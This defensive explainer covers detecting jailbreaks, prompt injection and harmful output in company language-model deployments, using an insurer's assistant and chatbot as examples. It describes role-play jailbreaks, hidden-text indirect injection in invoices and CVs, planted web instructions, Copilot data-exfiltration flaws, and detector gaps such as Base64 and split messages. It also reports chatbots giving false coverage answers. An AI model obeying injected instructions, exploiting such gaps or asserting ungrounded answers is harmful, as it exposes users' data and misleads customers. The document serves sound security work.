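# Detecting jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful outputs in company use of language models

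## What can go wrong when a company uses a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text so far. Companies that use these models in help desks, search boxes and office software face two problems that their older software rarely caused. People can manipulate a model through wording alone, and a model can produce toxic, biased or false output even when nobody has manipulated it. Many companies respond by inspecting the model's inputs and outputs and flagging the risky ones. This resembles data loss prevention (DLP), software that inspects data as people store, use or send it, and warns, blocks or logs when the data matches a policy.

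An insurer might have two systems that use language models. Employees have an assistant that reads their mail and the shared claim files, writes summaries, and on request sends messages and updates claim records. Because it can send messages and update records, it is an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions through tools. Customers have a chatbot on the public website that answers questions about cover by searching the insurer's policy documents. It can't change anything.

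### What the model reads

Both systems give the model more than the user's question. When a customer asks whether travel insurance covers a lost umbrella, the chatbot's software puts a system prompt before the question and adds passages that a search has retrieved from the policy documents. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the insurer's developers, such as to be polite, discuss only insurance and never promise a payout. The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, including the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved passages. In the employee assistant, the retrieved text may well be an email from a stranger.

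NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that the comparison leads people to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. A language model predicts what comes next in a run of text and has no separate place for data, so it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection in the way that SQL injection can be.

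Model makers label the parts of a prompt (system, user, tool output) and train their models to give some parts priority over others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a text largely from its style, which makes the labels less effective. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's internal confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

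*ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the boundary between instructions and data into the model by giving each a different numerical encoding. The modified models kept the two apart better in tests, which is encouraging but still some way from the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. David C also grants that marking outside text as data makes attacks harder. For now, the insurer has an unreliable boundary and can't tell in advance where it will fail.

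### Jailbreaks and direct injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce content that its rules forbid. For example, a customer angry about a claim asks an insurer's chatbot for an insulting limerick that names the claims adjuster. The model refuses because its maker trained it not to write abuse about real people. The customer then asks for a story in which a rude parrot recites the limerick, and the model writes it. The user causes this kind of failure, but it can harm almost anyone. Here it harms the adjuster slightly, and the insurer too if a screenshot spreads. More dangerous content can harm people who never used the chatbot. NIST lists role-play among the standard methods, along with putting the request into a form that safety training didn't cover, such as a less common language. A detector therefore has to identify the forbidden request even when it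 is disguised or, failing that, recognise the method used to disguise it.

Direct prompt injection is text that the user types to override the instructions of the application's developer. It targets the task the developer gave the model, and its content can be harmless, as it was in the example that gave the technique its name. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes how Riley Goodside prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to output a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still output the phrase.

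Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. A tweet had used the term that May, but Willison's post popularized it. Within days, strangers were using prompt injection to steer a recruitment startup's Twitter bot.

A direct injection usually harms the company that runs the application. The chatbot may stop doing its job, reveal the system prompt or, if the model has tools, act on the systems connected to it. To catch an injection, a detector needs the developer's instructions so that it can check whether the user's input conflicts with them. For example, a request for a sonnet is normal in a writing app, but in a chatbot that may discuss only insurance, it is a weak attempt to change the chatbot's job.

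### Indirect injection

In all of Willison's early examples, the attacker typed the instructions directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which a third party plants instructions in an email, document or web page that the model later reads. They named this indirect prompt injection.

Suppose a garage sends the insurer a repair invoice with a line of white text on the white page, asking any AI that reads it to end its summary with the word "marmalade". A claims handler asks the assistant for a summary and gets a decent one ending in "marmalade". The word is harmless, but the garage, which has no account on the insurer's system, has controlled part of what an employee reads, and it could have chosen text that made it money. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that gets the applicant through a recruiter's screening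 model.

The person harmed is often the user, as NIST points out, and has done nothing wrong. Greshake and colleagues list several ways for malicious instructions to reach the model, including web pages that a search retrieves, emails, images, and snippets that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes in. They also describe a worm, an email that makes a mail assistant send the same instructions to other people. The severity of the harm depends on the tools the model can use. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, which for the insurer's assistant means sending mail in an employee's name and editing claims. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates assistants over private company documents as high risk, citing both the private data and injection through the documents.

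If an employee asks a language model to summarize an invoice, a detector that checks only the employee's message will find a harmless request. To catch a prompt injection, it also has to check the invoice, including any text people can't see, for instructions telling the model to do something the employee didn't ask for.

### Harm that nobody provoked

Harmful output is an answer that is illegal, dangerous, toxic, biased or materially false, whether or not anyone tried to cause it. Any of the attacks above can produce it, but so can ordinary use. For example, the customer with the lost umbrella asks whether it is covered, and the chatbot says yes even though the policy excludes umbrellas. The customer relies on the answer and loses money, or the insurer ends up paying for a loss it had not agreed to cover.

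Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that search chatbots were already making factual mistakes and producing unsettling answers without adversarial prompting. The security nonprofit OWASP includes misinformation in its 2026 list of the top risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's definition depends on whether the wrong answer looks credible enough to influence a decision. The umbrella answer easily meets this definition, and it contains no suspicious words. A detector could catch it only by comparing it with the policy documents. This comparison checks the answer's groundedness, which is the degree to which the source documents given to the model support it.

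Toxic answers are easier to recognise, but they're rare, so testing can miss them. A case study in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) used a set of prompts of which the vast majority were unlikely to draw a toxic reply from current models. Some toxicity still appeared, but measuring it finely enough took 100 answers per prompt, where 10 had been enough elsewhere. A question that got a civil answer in testing can therefore get a toxic one in use, and a detector that screens only the questions has little information for predicting when that will happen.

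### A dispute over words

Not everyone separates jailbreaks from prompt injection this way. OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, including input from a legitimate user with no bad purpose. SC Media gives two examples: a user who asks a chatbot to ignore its safety guardrails (a jailbreak) and an instruction hidden in public data (an indirect injection). NIST's 2025 edition lists both jailbreaks and direct injection under "direct prompting attacks". An earlier edition had placed jailbreaking inside prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. By March 2024, Willison (2024) was complaining that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison's own test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, counts an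 attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

A detector sold as stopping prompt injection may mostly recognise jailbreaks that users type, and would then do very little about the injection in the garage's invoice.

### Suspicious form, harmful intent

Some prompts are hard to classify under any of these definitions. For example, a member of the insurer's security team might test the customer chatbot with known jailbreaks. These are the same prompts an attacker would send, so a detector that flags them is working properly. NIST lists expert attacks of this sort, known as red teaming, among the ways to find out how vulnerable a model is. The tester differs from an attacker in having permission, which the text of the prompt doesn't show. Security staff can also have prompts flagged that contain no jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes an objection that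 asking a model to fix the bugs in a file and write tests for the patch is "not a guardrail bypass", though a crude filter may flag it as hacking.

Suppose an employee who writes crime novels asks the assistant which poisons a Victorian doctor might have missed. The subject is alarming, but the question doesn't try to get round a rule, so it isn't a jailbreak, and the answer is ordinary popular history. If the novelist then asks for a recipe with doses, the answer could do harm even if the novel is real, because the recipe would work just as well for someone who isn't writing one. In this case the answer is a better guide than the asker's purpose, which no detector can verify.

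A customer asks an insurer's chatbot to explain the policy excess in the voice of a pirate. The request uses role-play, as some jailbreaks do, but doesn't ask for anything harmful. If the system prompt requires a professional tone, the request is strictly a direct prompt injection because it conflicts with that instruction, but a company could reasonably decide not to care.

In the last case, the security team emails all staff a warning about planted instructions that quotes an example in full, and an employee asks the assistant to summarise it. (The posts by David C and Willison also contain such examples.) The security team didn't include the example to take control of anything, so judged by intent it isn't an injection. But the model can't reliably distinguish a quoted instruction from one it should follow, so it might follow the example. Under OWASP's broader definition, that would be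 prompt injection even though there is no attacker. A filter that blocks the best-known attack phrases would block the team's warning, and it can still miss real attacks because, as David C warns, attackers have endless ways to rephrase them.

Suspicious form and harmful intent are separate properties. Suspicious form is a matter of wording, such as role-play, hidden text or commands addressed to a machine. Harmful intent is what the writer is after, and a detector can only guess at it from the wording and any other information it has about the sender. Existing detectors specialise to some extent. According to the overview in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), Prompt Guard looks for injection and jailbreak attempts, while Llama Guard sorts prompts and answers by type of harm. The pirate is more likely to cause problems for a detector like Prompt Guard, and the novelist for one like Llama Guard.

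### Hits and false alarms

A detector is any program that labels a prompt or an answer as risky or safe. Some detectors are guard models, which are language models trained specifically for this work. Others are general-purpose judges, which are ordinary language models with a written instruction to do the labelling. Many detectors produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the detector flags an item.

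The detection rate, often called recall in research papers, is the share of risky items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are risky. These measures can differ widely for the same detector. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a filter meant to stop staff from leaking confidential data or receiving unethical answers. The figures for a simulated set of workplace prompts are consistent with 22 risky prompts and 28 harmless ones. The filter caught 15 of the 22 risky prompts, a detection rate of 68.2%. It also flagged 22 of the 28 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 78.6%. Of its 37 flags, 15 were correct, so precision was 40.5%. The paper's introduction gives a false positive rate below 12%, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Most of the false alarms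 came from harmless mentions of internal project names and general architectural terms. Close to half of the test prompts were risky. The share would presumably be far smaller in a real office, which would lower precision further.

All three numbers also depend on which items people labeled as risky before the test. Flagging the security team's bulletin is a false positive if "risky" means that the author meant harm, but correct if it means that the model might follow the text. The same detector can therefore flag the same items and score differently on two tests that use different definitions.

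## How often do these failures happen?

Nobody seems to have published the share of prompts that are risky in ordinary company use. Existing counts measure related things, such as reported flaws, instructions planted on public web pages, and vulnerabilities that researchers found in one popular assistant. These counts don't all support the same conclusion.

### A vote and an incident count

The best-known ranking of these risks is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which has a new edition published in August (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on the judgment of practitioners. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, reports in an article quoting the project's founder, Steve Wilson, that 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to sort.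 The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter, because the project leaders didn't think a single noisy year of data should outweigh practitioners' judgment.

Prompt injection came first, as in the previous editions, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, while its incident count put it near the top. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from another security vendor, calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation finished seventh, up from ninth. The vote and the incident counts agreed much more closely on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means that an agent has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs.

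An insurer would worry first about the garage's invoice if it based its plans on the vote, but more about the umbrella if it based them on the incidents.

The word "incident" overstates some of this data, because a vulnerability database mostly lists flaws found in named products, whether or not anyone used those flaws to do harm. Such a database is also unlikely to have an entry for an assistant that one insurer built for its own staff. An attack could be listed under its result instead of its cause, since an injection that ends in stolen email is also a disclosure of sensitive information. The total can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations and documents the 7,714 incidents came from.

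### Well defended, or overrated?

OWASP attributes the low count of injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is reasonable, since good defences can keep the count low, and a low count therefore doesn't mean they were a waste of money. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

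This explanation would fit almost any result. It treats the low count as a sign that people are defending against injection, but a high count would have been treated as a sign that injection is dangerous. Testing it would require knowing whether companies with weak defences suffer more injections than companies with strong ones, or how many attempts the strong ones block, and neither can be learned from a collection of public incident reports.

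Wilson's comments to ReversingLabs also cast doubt on this explanation. He said that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that prompt injection is now commonly considered unavoidable. If detection is that unreliable, it can't be the main reason for the low count. Perhaps strict limits on what models can access are companies' main protection. Otherwise, either successful attacks are going unrecorded or few serious attackers are trying.

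Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the threat. Many of them defend against it for a living, and OWASP takes sponsorship from companies that sell AI security, including WitnessAI, which became a gold sponsor in September. The vote could still be right, but this group would not be quick to notice if the problem were small.

To decide between these interpretations, we need evidence about attempts, including failed ones. The public web is one of the few places where outsiders can count attempts.

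### Instructions planted on the public web

Two teams have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for text that gives orders to AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, processed about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and got 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases. More than half were not injections, because tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

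That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They came from only 285 hosts. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The researchers then sorted the instructions by apparent purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
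| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

(Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

Many of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found come from publishers trying to annoy or repel the programs that copy their sites, and the findings don't suggest widespread crime. The most common wording tells the AI to return a string of random numbers. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted about four-fifths of the instructions in their own pages, and visitors' comments accounted for only 220. Many of the instructions also aren't new, since about two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already carried one then.

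Some of the rarer types would still matter to a company. The researchers found 48 instructions promoting a job candidate, the same trick as in David C's example of the CV with hidden text. The few attempts to steal data or run commands mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to customer records and payment systems.

The team tested 100 of the planted instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model got each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that would have shown the instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Closed-source commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model warned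 about the instruction and then followed it.

These rates probably understate the danger to an agent. The models were only writing summaries and had no tools to misuse, and most of the instructions were crude and not aimed at any particular system. Some of the low rates also make the models look more resistant than they were. When given the full raw response from the web server, the models followed the instructions only 0.2% of the time, but about a quarter of all runs with that input ended in an error because it was too long.

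Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text belonged on the page, and then had people check the results. It found a similar mix of pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, notes meant to improve AI summaries, and requests that AI systems stay away. A few instructions tried to steal data or delete the reader's files. Most of these seemed to be experiments or jokes by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

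Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the most worrying number in either study, and the hardest to interpret because, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, Google did not estimate how common these instructions are. The increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Forcepoint, a security vendor, searched for live examples around the same time. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one that contained a complete PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any AI agent able to make payments. Forcepoint's researchers also found the same templates on several domains, which they took as a hint of organised tooling. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

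All of these searches can miss planted instructions. A search for known English phrases won't find an instruction in Polish or one that avoids the usual wording. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, and a hostile site can show AI agents a different page from the one other visitors see. More importantly for the insurer, none of the scans covers email. Someone attacking one particular company's assistant would have little reason to plant a web page and wait when they could email the claims department.

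### Holes in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is one of the mass-market products most similar to the insurer's employee assistant. It can read a worker's email, chats and files, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to make it leak them.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw it named SearchLeak. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files*, the flaw exposed emails, calendar details and indexed files. Underhill (2026) notes in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that an attacker could reach only what the victim had permission to see. For a claims handler, that might be thousands of customers' files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Varonis demonstrated the flaw, and The Hacker News reported no observed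 attacks.

Press reports differ on the severity of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that Microsoft rated it 10 out of 10.

The latest disclosure, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), came on December 3 and described three more ways to get data out of Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, another company that sells AI security. The attacks again put work email, chats and files at risk, and the victim didn't have to open or click anything. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Cato says it doesn't know of anyone exploiting them.

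SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* covered an earlier flaw, EchoLeak, which could have exposed data from a user's connected Microsoft 365 services in 2025. Microsoft patched it and said nobody had exploited it. The Next Web described another earlier flaw, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it the following January.

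How much "no known exploitation" means depends on who says it. Microsoft runs the service and can look for traces of an attack, so its statement about EchoLeak is some evidence that nobody exploited the flaw. Cato can't search Microsoft's systems, so its statement about ReLeak means little more than that it hasn't heard of a victim.

Even so, the Copilot disclosures are evidence against the idea that strong defences explain the low incident count. Microsoft has far more money and expertise to spend on security than an insurer does, yet researchers still got through several times in about a year and a half, so these routes were open to criminals whether or not they used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the ReLeak team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato has a product to sell, which is a reason to discount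 the verdict but not to doubt the three working attacks.

The most likely explanation is that few capable attackers have bothered to try so far. This fits Google's account, in which attackers weigh effort against reward. Until recently, injection seemed exotic and difficult, and hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. Google expects both to change, because AI systems are now more capable and attackers are using agents to automate their work. If that's right, "overrated" fairly describes how often injection has caused recorded harm, but it's a poor forecast of future harm. Ranking injection first makes much more sense as a judgment about how bad a successful attack could be than about how often one happens. OWASP's main advice, to build the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important, is sound whether the ranking is read as a judgment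 of severity or of frequency.

### Wrong answers and who pays for them

Misinformation must be underreported too, and probably more so. If a customer is wrongly told that an umbrella is covered and gives up after finding out, the incident won't appear in any database. Misinformation still ranks near the top of OWASP's incident data, which is a good reason to think the voters placed it too low.

OWASP's explanation is that wrong answers increasingly lead to wrong actions. In a hypothetical example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. The insurer's assistant could do similar damage by misreading a claim and then updating the record.

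The best-known case on who is responsible for what a chatbot tells customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept such requests after the trip, as explained on another page of its website, which the chatbot's answer linked to. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

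Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. Air Canada also said the customer could have checked the correct page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

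This is a small-claims ruling from one Canadian province, and it doesn't bind other courts. The conversation took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well not have used a large language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so the insurer could owe the customer for the umbrella even though the customer could have read the exclusion in the policy.

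Wrong answers can cost much more when they end up in paid work. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000. Its report on the computer system behind welfare penalties had cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that its team had used an OpenAI model. The refund was only part of the fee, and it doesn't include the staff time spent on corrections or any harm to the firm from the publicity.

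In both cases, the company that passed on the false statement paid, and the amounts ranged from less than the price of a flight to part of a consulting fee. Neither case shows how often these failures happen.

### Employees who jailbreak company tools

Very little public data exists on how often employees jailbreak the tools their employers give them. The counts above can't fill this gap because they cover product flaws recorded in a vulnerability database and text found by scanning web pages. When a claims handler gets the assistant to write something its rules forbid, the evidence is normally in the employer's logs, which a company has few reasons to publish.

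Even the logs can be hard to interpret. An employee who rephrases a request three times because the assistant wrongly refused an ordinary task can look a lot like someone probing for a weakness. The insurer could only get a useful figure by having someone read a sample of its own conversations.

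## How is data loss prevention adapted to prompts?

Many companies already run data loss prevention (DLP) software on their email and files, and vendors now sell versions for language models. Much of the technology is easy to adapt. However, DLP is designed to detect confidential data being sent out, so it can miss jailbreaks and planted instructions, which enter through the model's input and may contain nothing confidential.

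### How DLP finds a card number

DLP software inspects data in three states. Data at rest sits in storage, like the insurer's shared claim files. Data in use is open on someone's device, where a claims handler might copy it to a USB stick. Data in motion is crossing a network, for example as an email attachment. Microsoft's DLP software scans both existing and new files in SharePoint, the company's file-sharing service, but only new messages in its mail service. A list of card numbers that has sat in a mailbox there for years won't produce a match until somebody sends it on.

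The simplest way to find sensitive data is to search for a pattern. The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, for example, looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, a checksum that catches mistyped card numbers.

| | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
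| After doubling | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The second row adds up to 80, which is a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as 3, the total is 81 and the number fails. Any other single wrong digit would also make it fail.

About one in ten random numbers would also pass the checksum, so the rule also checks for supporting evidence. Digits and a valid checksum alone give a low-confidence match. An expiry date or a keyword such as "cardholder" within 300 characters makes it a high-confidence match. This helps, but the keywords also include "reference number", which appears in many insurance letters. The rule could therefore flag a long claim reference that passed the checksum as a high-confidence credit card match.

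Exact matching avoids most of these mistakes by checking text against the company's own records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a method that first uses a pattern to find a candidate, such as a social security number. It then compares a hash of the candidate (a scrambled value that identifies the original without revealing it) with hashes of up to 100 million rows of company data. A matching name or date of birth nearby raises confidence in the match. The company uploads only the hashes, so Microsoft never receives the records.

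Document fingerprinting recognises forms. The company uploads a blank claim form, and the software stores a hash of its word pattern and looks for documents that contain the same words. For a partial match, the company sets the share of the text that must match, from 30% to 90%. Fingerprinting misses password-protected files and files that contain only images. It would presumably also miss a customer's answers if a claims handler copied them from a completed form without the form's own wording.

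For material with no fixed pattern or wording, a company can train a classifier on examples that belong to a category and examples that don't. According to Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers*, training takes hundreds of examples, and the classifier then identifies an item by what it is instead of by particular elements in it. Microsoft suggests using one for legal documents or merger plans. Of the four methods, this is the closest to what a jailbreak detector does.

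A DLP rule joins a condition to an action. In one of Microsoft's examples, the condition is that an email to someone outside the company contains 95 social security numbers. The software can then warn the sender, block the email but let the sender override by giving a reason, or block it outright. It can also quarantine stored files, and it records what happened. A simulation mode lets the company see what a new rule would have matched before enforcing it.

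### What carries over to prompts

An insurer that wants to stop staff from pasting customers' card numbers into a chatbot can use nearly all of its existing data loss prevention tools unchanged. In a Microsoft demonstration, someone types protected content by hand into the website of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and the browser blocks it when they try to submit it. The pattern and policy are the same ones that already protect email.

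Vendors have also kept DLP's graded actions and records. Model Armor is a Google service that screens prompts and answers for other companies' applications. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting in "inspect only" mode, which, like DLP's simulation mode, logs violations without stopping anything, and switching to "inspect and block" after studying the logs.

Redaction arguably suits prompts better than email. A person who receives an email usually needs the real account number, but a model can summarise a claim without it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* (2025), guidance from an industry body, recommends replacing names, account numbers and similar values with placeholders before the prompt reaches the model. The software then restores the real values in the answer if the user has permission to see them.

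The guidance goes too far in presenting this as a direct remedy for prompt injection. If the garage's invoice contained an instruction to forward a claim file, the insurer's assistant could still forward it. The placeholders would help only by making the stolen file less useful.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A card number can be checked by its checksum, and exact matching against a table of customer records can confirm that it belongs to one of the insurer's customers. Jailbreaks have no checksum and can't all be listed in advance, so a detector has to estimate from the wording whether a prompt is malicious (the next section explains how).

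DLP involves guesswork too, since a classifier that looks for merger plans has no checksum to confirm a match either. But people who write merger plans don't usually disguise them. Most DLP rules are meant to catch employees who are careless or in a hurry, and a determined thief could always encrypt a file or photograph the screen. Someone who writes a jailbreak is deliberately trying to get past the model's rules and any detector. An attacker with access to the insurer's public chatbot can also try different wordings until one works.

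Attackers benefit when the model can interpret text that the detector can't. Model Armor doesn't decode text in Base64, a common way of writing any data as letters and digits, although many language models can read it. It also inspects each prompt and answer separately, so it could miss a request that a user splits across several harmless-looking messages. Email DLP has similar gaps. A thief can split a card number between two emails, but needs the recipient to be an accomplice who puts it back together. An attacker using a language model doesn't need an accomplice, because the model will combine the pieces.

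A DLP rule on outgoing email would not flag the garage's invoice, because it arrives from outside and contains no customer data. The harm appears later, in what the assistant writes or does, so a company has to inspect retrieved documents and answers as well as requests.

Retrieval causes another problem for rules that depend on a document's classification. Systems like the insurer's chatbot often split documents into short passages before searching them. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that this can defeat classification, because a document's context is often what makes it confidential. For example, a paragraph about repair costs looks ordinary without the heading that ties it to a court case.

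### SafeGPT's two-sided check

Desai and colleagues designed SafeGPT, the filter whose false alarms were described earlier, to inspect both what staff send and what the model returns. It first searches each prompt for patterns such as card numbers and access keys. A model then looks for sensitive names, using their context to recognise them, and a third stage compares the text with a map of the company's internal projects and documents. The filter blocks high-risk text, shows a warning that the user has to confirm for medium-risk text, and replaces low-risk items with placeholders.

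Other classifiers check the model's answer for bias, abuse and breaches of company policy, and for factual errors where trusted sources are available. If they find a problem, SafeGPT first tries to rewrite the answer and refers it to a person only if that fails. In one of the paper's illustrations, a manager asks for help with a performance review. The request passes, as it would with DLP that checks only text sent to the model. But the draft answer contains language that suggests age discrimination, so SafeGPT rewrites it to focus on the employee's actual work.

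SafeGPT's design is sensible, but the test results give little support for its more elaborate parts. Desai and colleagues compared it with simpler filters on three sets of synthetic prompts.

| Filter | Personal data: detection rate | Policy violations: detection rate | Workplace prompts: detection rate | Workplace prompts: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 70.0% | 100% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
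| Patterns only | 66.7% | 0% | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| Name recognition only | 0% | 0% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Keyword list | 40.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

(None of the filters raised a false alarm on the first two sets.)

On personal data, SafeGPT caught 42 of 60 risky prompts, and plain pattern matching caught 40. When the researchers removed the pattern stage, SafeGPT's detection rate fell to 15%. Removing either the name recognition or the project map changed nothing. Those two stages should have helped more on the workplace prompts, which contained more contextual information, but a plain keyword list caught every risky workplace prompt with fewer false alarms than SafeGPT. Desai and colleagues say SafeGPT's false positive rate is high because they deliberately chose to over-block. This explanation is less convincing because the extra blocking caught little more than the simpler methods did.

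SafeGPT caught all 45 policy violations, while the other filters caught none because they look for confidential data and could not recognise an abusive or biased answer. This result supports checking answers with a tool that can assess their meaning, but it provides little evidence of how well SafeGPT would do against another program built for the same job.

The paper's introduction also reports an end-to-end test with no leaks, which seems hard to reconcile with the 18 prompts that got through in the personal-data test. The researchers studied accidental leaks and didn't test deliberate attempts to evade the filter, so the insurer can't use SafeGPT's results to judge how a two-sided filter would cope with jailbreaks.

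### Six places to inspect

Whatever the detector, it can only check text that passes through it. A company has roughly six places to put one.

| Place | What it can inspect | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or device | What staff type, paste or upload on managed devices | Personal devices, documents retrieved on the server, tool calls made there | Yes, before the text leaves |
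| Network proxy | Traffic that the company routes through the proxy and decrypts | Devices outside that route, documents retrieved on the server, tool calls made there | Yes |
| Edge of a web application | Visitors' requests from any device | Documents the application retrieves later, most tool calls | Yes |
| API gateway | The full prompt that an application sends to the model, and the answer | Applications that bypass the gateway, what a tool does once called | Yes |
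| Code inside the application | Anything the developer submits, including retrieved documents and tool calls | Anything the developer leaves out, all other applications | Yes, if the code acts on the result |
| The AI vendor's logs | Conversations in company accounts from any device, sometimes tool calls | Personal accounts, often applications built on the vendor's API | No, they only record |

Vendors often use "prompt" to mean only the user's message, so a product that "scans all prompts" may never examine the system prompt or the retrieved documents, where the garage's instruction would be.

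### Between employees and outside chatbots

Checks in the browser or on the device suit staff who use public chatbots. These checks can inspect text before the browser encrypts it and stop it from leaving. They can't stop a claims handler from using a chatbot on a personal phone.

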